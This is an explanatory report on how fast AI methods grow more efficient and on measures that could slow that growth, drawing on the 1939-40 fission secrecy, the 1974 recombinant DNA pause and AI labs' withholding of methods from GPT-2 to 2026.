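# Measures that could slow algorithmic progress in AI

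## What algorithmic progress is and what it depends on

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the improvement in methods that reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Developers train a modern AI model by using software to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers it consists of, until it predicts text or solves problems well. Training takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A developer who wants a better model can buy more chips and do more arithmetic, or find a method that gets more out of each operation. Algorithmic progress includes new network designs and training procedures and, in most measurements, better training data.

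Image recognition offers a simple example. In 2012 a network called AlexNet had the best score on ImageNet, a test in which software must name the object in a photograph. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown later rebuilt a series of newer open-source networks and found that by 2019 developers could reach AlexNet's score with 44 times less training compute (computing power). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as one of the few early measurements of algorithmic progress in machine learning.

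Better algorithms can also raise a model's score without more compute. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as the company's GPT-3 from 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The example comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference year. If methods become three times as efficient while a developer doubles its hardware, effective compute grows sixfold.

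### How fast methods improve

The standard historical estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues gathered some 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores for predicting the next word in the same collections of text. They started from the scaling law, which describes how prediction error falls as the model and its training text grow. They then assumed that each unit of model size and each unit of text became more effective by a constant percentage a year, and estimated the percentages that best fit the data. On their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

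Over nine years, this rate adds up to a gain equivalent to roughly 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so hardware and spending still accounted for most of the progress. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. Their method also cannot separate better algorithms from better data, and it leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that the fit also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The true rate could be much slower once this is corrected for.

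Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They removed well-known innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most single changes made less than a twofold difference. They then trained two kinds of network at increasing sizes: the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and the transformer, which appeared in 2017, processes a whole passage at once and has since replaced the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy error threshold to 29-fold at a harder one and, by extrapolation, 352-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. A second change, dividing a compute budget more evenly between model size and training text, also helped more in large runs.

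These two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. That total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a developer with a tiny compute budget of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same years might be only 20-fold. If this is right, much of the measured progress consists of a few ideas that help more as compute budgets grow, and a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but the evidence for it is thin. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, so the results have to be extrapolated over several orders of magnitude to reach the compute budgets of 2023.

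Estimates for recent years are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They assumed that capability equals a constant times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of methods. They estimated the constant at 0.168 from families of models that share a training recipe. Better methods alone added 0.297 points of capability a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The constant is based on only three families, all Meta's Llama models, and the resulting range for the annual reduction in compute runs from none to 50-fold.

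Other estimates fall above and below this one. In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the Gundlach experiments, gives only 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay fixed. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says his best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and he suspects that better data explains much of it. Threefold a year is a fair estimate for the decade before 2023 but probably low for the present.

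### Falling cost and falling compute

In September 2026 Epoch AI published *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which reports a faster rate for a different quantity, the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. By mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) puts this drop at roughly 725-fold. At the average rate it would have been under 50-fold, so this pair of models is an extreme case.

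Unlike the earlier estimates, which measure the compute used to make a model, Roodman's figure measures the price of using a finished one. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts sellers' margins, even if methods don't change. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and his group, finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After adjusting for hardware and competition, it estimates that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year.

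The cost of running a model can rise even as the compute needed to train it falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives an example in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and does better on tests, but it costs more to run because it writes far more text before it answers. The distinction matters for policy because training compute limits who can build a dangerous model, while running cost limits how many copies of it anyone can run.

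### Four inputs and a growth equation

New methods come from research, which draws on four inputs: researchers, experiment compute, shared knowledge and AI labour. Researchers have the ideas and judge the results. Experiment compute is the computing power they use to test ideas, as distinct from that used for the final training run or for serving users. They need a lot of it because many changes, as OpenAI researcher Alex Paino put it, "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Shared knowledge is what a developer learns from other people's papers and code, and from staff who used to work elsewhere. AI labour is the research work that AI systems do, such as writing code and running tests.

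A standard equation from the economics of growth links research input to progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI. With slightly different symbols it reads:

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

- **g** is the growth rate of methods. On the continuous scale that the equation uses, threefold a year corresponds to g = ln 3, or about 1.10.
- **A** is the level that methods have already reached.
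- **R** is research input: researchers, experiment compute and AI labour taken together.
- **λ**, between 0 and 1, expresses how much extra input helps. It is below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work.
- **β**, above 0, expresses how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.
- **θ** is a constant for everything else that makes research productive.

This notation has no separate symbol for shared knowledge. If developers cannot see each other's work, they repeat it, so the same R yields less progress. This appears as a lower θ or λ.

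Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and a measure halves R. The growth rate is then multiplied by 0.5^0.6, a cut of about 34%. Progress slows from threefold a year (g = 1.10) to about twofold (g = 0.72), and improvement that used to take a year takes about eighteen months. The same measure would halve the growth rate if λ were 1, but cut it by less than a fifth if λ were 0.3. Nobody knows λ for AI research well enough to choose between these cases.

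A single cut also slows progress only temporarily. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grows roughly 2.4-fold a year. If R kept growing at that pace after the halving, it would return to its old level within ten months, leaving progress delayed by about that long. A permanent slowdown requires a measure that holds down the growth of R year after year.

When AI systems do research, R depends on A, because more efficient methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. Suppose R rises in proportion to A^η, where η is the strength of this effect. With a fixed stock of chips and people, the growth rate of A then varies as A^(λη − β). If λη is larger than β, each advance speeds up the next. This is the strong form of recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which each generation of AI speeds the building of the next. If λη is smaller than β, growth slows as A rises.

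Tadepalli estimates the ratio of λη to β at 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for the explosive case, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, the explosive case also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, a condition he thinks more likely to hold. He concludes that policymakers who want to slow AI should target efficiency first, and that at his central estimate, cutting the ratio by about 6% would rule out the explosive case. But given the wide interval, the necessary cut could be anywhere from nothing to more than half, and the model leaves out experiment compute.

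### Is compute or labour the bottleneck?

Economists disagree about how far more research labour can make up for less experiment compute. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the simpler version, labour and compute replace each other easily. The other version accounts for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest models. In that version labour and compute are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

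How much a cap on experiment compute would slow progress depends on how well labour can replace compute. In a stylised example, labour and compute both start at 1 and R is their harmonic mean, which makes them strong complements. Even unlimited labour then only doubles R, and once labour is plentiful, halving compute halves R, so a cap is a strong measure. If labour could replace compute completely, the same cut would hardly matter once AI researchers were abundant, and a cap would be a weak measure. In either case, visa limits on human researchers would do little once AI labour is abundant.

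Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that the compute bottleneck is weaker than it looks. Able and plentiful AI researchers could choose their experiments better, stop failing ones early and learn more from small runs. As methods improve, an experiment at a given level of capability also takes less compute. Ho, in the essay for Epoch AI, leans towards the opposite view. He takes the Gundlach results as a sign that fast progress needs growing training runs, though he allows that gains from better data may not depend on them. He suggests testing this directly by rationing the compute of a group of researchers and measuring how much they slow down. Until someone does this at a realistic scale, the dispute rests on a few short data series, which are also a weak basis for forecasting the effects of a compute cap.

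### The frontier and the followers

A frontier developer is a company or state programme that builds the most capable models of the day. A follower is a developer behind the frontier that benefits from methods others found first. The two groups progress in different ways, and a measure can slow one without slowing the other.

Scher measured what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. A critic objected in the comments that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, set the starting points too high. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the median stayed at 16-fold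 and the average fell to 44-fold. However, his estimates for single capability levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is fragile. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, and the critic agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up.

Followers move fast partly because the leader has shown what is possible, and partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied and took 3% of the compute. The leader has nobody to copy, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) traces advances at the frontier mainly to training compute. In its data, training compute grew close to 5,000-fold, compared with 7.5-fold for algorithmic improvements that all developers shared. It finds that technical progress has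 its largest effects below the frontier. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, so some have methods that others lack.

A measure aimed at methods alone would therefore leave the frontier's main source of growth, training compute, unaffected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. If halving R, as in the example above, reduced algorithmic progress to about twofold, effective compute would still grow about tenfold a year, a slowdown of only 14% on the continuous scale. A follower with a fixed stock of chips would slow by the full 34%, unless it could copy others' methods.

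### Why slow it down, and why not

Katja Grace, a founder of the research project AI Impacts, published "Let's think about slowing down AI" in December 2022, when slowing AI on purpose was unpopular even among people who worried about its risks. She argued that her colleagues had dismissed the option too quickly. She pointed out that societies already hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power, and that a race is not inevitable if the racers come to believe that winning would kill them too.

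Advocates of a slowdown mostly want time for research on how to keep AI systems safe and for governments to build institutions that can oversee them. A more specific argument is that slower algorithmic progress would keep rules based on compute workable for longer. Governments can monitor large data centres, and some proposals would restrict training runs above a threshold in FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that as methods improve, a dangerous model will take less compute to train, first falling below the threshold and later becoming feasible on small clusters that nobody monitors. At some point a single consumer chip might be enough.

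Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would delay benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work. The price of AI has fallen about four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), and people with little money benefit from that fall. Opponents also expect displacement, meaning that restricted work continues in another country, company or form, perhaps under less careful people. Some fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities if chips accumulate while methods stand still and someone then finds a better method. Safety researchers also use many of the same methods and machines as everyone else, so a measure can slow the safety work it was meant to allow time for.

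How much weight these arguments carry depends on the measure. Five questions help to judge each one:

1. **Whose progress slows?** It may be the frontier, the followers or both.
2. **By how much?** The answer depends on which input the measure reduces, how far other inputs can replace it, and how long the reduction lasts.
3. **How can developers evade it?** They may move the work abroad, hide it, relabel it or copy the results of others.
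4. **What does it cost?** The costs include lost benefits, lost freedom and lost safety research.
5. **Who could impose it?** Some measures need only one company's decision, others a national law or an agreement between rival states.

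## Scientists who held back their own work: nuclear fission in 1939–40 and recombinant DNA in 1974–75

Researchers can slow a field without any law by agreeing to hold back their own work. Nuclear physicists tried this in 1939 and again, with more success, in 1940, and molecular biologists did it in 1974. The physicists kept experimenting but withheld their papers, which mainly slows people who depend on published results. The biologists stopped doing certain experiments, which also slows the most advanced research.

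### Szilard's attempt in 1939

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes it. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee physicist, saw that if each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and perhaps drive a bomb. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot's team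 published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication. When he heard of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which decides whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected Joliot to agree to withhold results if Columbia stayed silent, because otherwise Columbia would see the French results without sharing its own.

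On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington that had seen a different, harmless kind of neutron agreed to withhold its later papers.

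Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. The cables that Weart quotes point instead to a press release about the Washington group, which made it seem that the secret was already out. On 7 April Joliot's team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The journal printed it on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

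The groups at Columbia and in Paris were the only two then making this kind of measurement. An agreement between them would have been enough to keep the result secret for a time, but the attempt to withhold it failed within about three weeks.

### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and pressed his colleagues individually to hold back their work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The result meant that graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side, and Fermi complied. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton also agreed to delay a paper.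 He had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission.

Then, on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the production of element 93, neptunium, which was the first step in Turner's process. The two had not seen the connection with fission, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

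By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a more reliable system. He had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors would send him any fission paper they were unsure about publishing, and he would mail it to a subcommittee of six and report their decision. Papers that were held back would eventually be published with their original submission dates. In *Gregory Breit*, a 1975 interview with Weart for the American Institute of Physics, Breit recalled that there was scepticism about the plan and that prejudice against Szilard kept him off the panel.

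Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, though it had no legal power. According to the Smyth Report, it was still nominally operating in June 1945. Voluntary restraint probably had most of its effect early on, because most physicists soon joined war projects and few had papers to submit.

Nobody had settled how the arrangement would end. In early 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium, which the *Physical Review* did not print until April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the letters that the journal's editor, John Tate, exchanged with two other physicists before he released a batch of 18 withheld items. One of them, Richard Tolman, told Tate that he had no legal duty to consult anyone but that it would be prudent to do so. By then the government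 had described plutonium in some detail in the Smyth Report.

### Did the secrecy delay anyone?

The best evidence that secrecy worked is the carbon measurement. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publication of Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Published work could help a rival. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, describes how a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls in Britain gave two Soviet physicists the basis for calculating how much uranium a bomb needs. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it.

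But the German programme had other weaknesses. Holloway mentions that German physicists were divided, and that Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, was unclear about how much uranium was required and asked the government for very little money. Secrecy about carbon also misled allies. French physicists who had escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them.

The general idea of an atomic bomb was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of the public reaction, says it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. A *New York Times* headline of 30 April that year began "Vision Earth Rocked by Isotope Blast", as quoted in Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

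The lack of new publications helped reveal that secret work was under way. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked for new articles on uranium and found that they had stopped appearing. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. He had other signs as well. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had publicly announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

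The letter's influence is uncertain. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry, cites a Soviet science official who remembered Flyorov's letters as an essential factor in the decision to start the project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995) doubts that the letter alone would have been enough. A spy had already given Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941, but the Soviet leadership did nothing with it at first, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

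That project remained small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb would work. Stalin then made it a crash programme, and his scientists tested a bomb four years later. Holloway believes they could have built one without espionage, though more slowly. In August 1945 they were also short of uranium. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the first reactor. Withholding a paper does less to slow a rival that lacks materials. The record makes it plausible that withheld papers delayed the German reactor, but gives little reason to think they delayed the Soviet bomb by much.

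### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Biologists in the 1970s learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to splice genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Their method soon let many laboratories do work that only a few had been able to attempt.

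The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to assemble a committee, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues, Cohen and Boyer among them, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already carry;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

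The signatories asked only that researchers weigh the risks before doing other experiments that spliced animal DNA into bacteria. They also called on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and they announced an international meeting for early 1975. The halt was therefore narrow and had a date by which the field would reconsider it.

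The request had no force beyond the standing of the people who made it and the disapproval a violator could expect. Berg later recalled that everyone complied, though many resented it. He had an interest in remembering full compliance, but no serious breach came to light.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in late February 1975. Some wanted to drop the restrictions altogether, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. The meeting agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk increased. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and restricted rooms, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, stayed off limits.

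The voluntary halt had lasted seven months. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines along the same lines and made compliance a condition of its grants. It began relaxing them in 1978, as biologists came to think the dangers were smaller than they had feared.

Competition soon strained the rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The following year a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a maximum-containment laboratory in England. Genentech, a private company not bound by the guidelines, succeeded first, using genes that its partners had synthesised chemically. The strictest precautions did not apply to such genes.

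### Why some of these restraints held

| Restraint | Who had to agree | What enforced it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's pact, 1939 | Fission laboratories in four countries, above all Columbia and Paris | Personal appeals | About three weeks |
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Editors of American journals | Editors' control over printing, and the war | Five years, with military secrecy taking over much of the work |
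| Berg letter, 1974 | Every laboratory able to do the named experiments | Reputation among colleagues | Seven months |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | The NIH, then its grant holders | Loss of funding | Years, in steadily looser form |

Szilard needed every laboratory with a result to stay quiet, so one refusal was enough to defeat him. Breit needed only the editors to cooperate, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office and an author who disagreed with Breit's committee had few other places to publish. The NIH had similar power over biologists through its grants. In both cases, a few institutions controlled something researchers could not easily do without.

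These institutions also made compliance easier. Joliot had feared losing credit, and Breit's system of dated submissions protected scientists' credit, although young physicists with nothing in print were still at a disadvantage. Szilard had suggested paying them extra, but the government committee he approached did not act.

The biologists probably found it easier to agree because their pause was narrow and a meeting was already planned. A researcher could give up tumour-virus experiments for a few months and work on something else. Breit's system had no planned end and lasted longer. A deadline is evidently not essential when a war gives people a strong enough reason to comply, but few other emergencies are likely to be as persuasive.

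### What carries over to AI

AI has no counterpart to Tate's office. Researchers post papers on preprint servers, where no committee reviews whether a result is too dangerous to share, and code can spread within hours. A conference could reject a paper on those grounds, but the paper would usually be online already. Public funders also have less influence, because private companies pay for most frontier work. A rule like the NIH's would cover many university groups but not the developers with the most computing power.

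The companies are the closest thing to a point of control, because there are few of them and each can forbid its staff to publish. Joliot stood to lose by staying quiet, but an AI company gains an advantage over its rivals by keeping a useful method to itself, and several now do so for commercial reasons. This secrecy slows followers, and it slows frontier developers to the extent that they learn from one another, but each company's own experiments continue. It also conceals less than the physicists' silence did, because companies announce their models and sell access to them, so followers can still use distillation.

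A halt to experiments, as in 1974, would slow frontier AI research directly, but it would be harder to arrange than it was in biology. Biologists earned credit by publishing, so a laboratory that broke the halt could not get credit for the result without exposing itself. An AI company can profit from a forbidden method for years without describing it to anyone, and its competitors know this. The halt would also need clear conditions for ending. Berg's colleagues were waiting for weakened bacteria and laboratory standards, which they could develop within a year or two, but AI researchers have no agreed equivalent.

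Choosing which experiments to stop would also be harder in AI than it was in biology. Biologists could name tumour viruses and toxin genes in advance, whereas most improvements in AI efficiency look like ordinary engineering until someone tests them at scale. If a halt removed a tenth of all research input, the growth equation with λ at 0.6 gives a slowdown of about 6%, and less if the researchers moved to neighbouring topics. The effect would be far larger if the halt covered an idea as important as the transformer. But the transformer's inventors presented it as a better way to translate text, so a committee like Breit's would have had little reason to stop it.

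## AI companies that stopped publishing their methods, from GPT-2 to 2026

In the 2010s the large AI companies published research much as universities do, partly because good researchers wanted to work where they could publish. The leading American developers now keep most of their training methods secret. They made this change mainly to protect their business, and few meant to slow the field. But it reduces shared knowledge, one of the four inputs to research, so it gives some idea of what deliberate secrecy could achieve.

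A company can hold back different things, and some matter more to a follower than others:

| What the company does | What outsiders still get | What a follower has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the paper | The product, or news that it exists | Rediscover the method |
| Delays the paper | The method, some months late | Wait, or find the method sooner |
| Withholds the code | A description of the method | Write and debug its own version |
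| Withholds the model weights | The method, and perhaps the code | Pay for its own training run |

Withholding weights alone conceals no method. Releasing them reveals the network's design, but not how the developer chose the data or trained the model.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it did so because people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce its results, but hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.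 It did not aim to slow research, and warned that nobody could control work of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, in May, August and November 2019, and let selected partners study the biggest ones early. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons. Some researchers praised the decision, but Sam Bowman of New York University thought it slowed researchers down without any real long-term benefit to safety. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt.

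By August, more than five groups had replicated the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Several of them chose to cooperate. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI each held back their largest model. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, had planned to release his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*.

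This informal restraint ended within days of OpenAI's August update, when two master's students at Brown University released a model as large as the full GPT-2. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the two students had never worked on language models before. They adapted code from Grover, the Washington team's model, and estimated that training required about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. OpenAI had not explained how it filtered its training text and did not answer their questions, so they had to guess. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed duplicates and very short documents. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most standard tests. Their dataset was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created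 by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model in November. Its announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, acknowledges that motivated people could replicate language models without the company's help. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made withholding the model pointless.

The staged release therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. It did not slow work at the frontier, where Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter version by August. GPT-2 is also weak evidence about the effects of keeping methods secret, because OpenAI had described its method in the paper, and the method was mostly a scaled-up version of earlier work.

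### From GPT-3 to DeepMind's embargo

In 2020 OpenAI still described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail, though it did not release the weights. It stopped publishing such details with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the model is a transformer trained to predict text and then adjusted using human feedback. It omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

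The report did contain one useful result. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error by fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to much smaller models trained in the same way. Here L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. Competitors thus learned that such forecasts work for very large models, which makes an expensive training run less risky, but they did not learn how to build GPT-4.

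Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said "Flat out, we were wrong" about the company's earlier openness (quoted from The Verge by Boucher). He expected AI to become so powerful that giving it away would be unwise. Critics replied that outsiders would find it harder to develop safeguards for a system they knew so little about (cited from press coverage by downes.ca).

Google DeepMind also made it harder to publish research that might help competitors, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The company required several approvals and could hold some papers back for six months, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). It blocked others outright, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. One researcher called a ban on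 publishing "a career killer". In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of the Norwegian company Iris.ai warned that a project like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might no longer reach outside scientists so easily.

An embargo gives the company a head start of known length, after which everyone can use the method, whereas a blocked paper may never appear. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an unpublished paper has been embargoed or blocked.

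In 2023, Anthropic said that it rarely published work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. But like its rivals, it also gains commercially from keeping such work private.

### What developers publish in 2026

American developers still publish a lot about their models, but little about how they train them. They typically release a model with a system card or model card, which describes its capabilities, safety tests and known risks. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many models with open weights and technical reports on their architecture and training, though they usually keep the training data private.

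*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Stanford University and other institutions, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, well below the year before (Stanford University, 2025). Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights, came third on compute but met only 44% of those indicators, so open weights do not guarantee a full account of how the developer made the model.

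AI start-ups publish few scientific papers. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and his team looked at all 317 private AI companies that had been worth over a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on the study. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work, so it understates how much they publish.

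The same article offers a commercial explanation. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company usually gains little from publishing. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody has paid Google to use it.

### How a secret delays a follower

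Developers who have to rediscover a leading company's method may repeat experiments that the company already knows will fail, since companies are even less likely to publish failures than successes. University researchers have fewer published results to check and extend, and few can afford large experiments to replace them.

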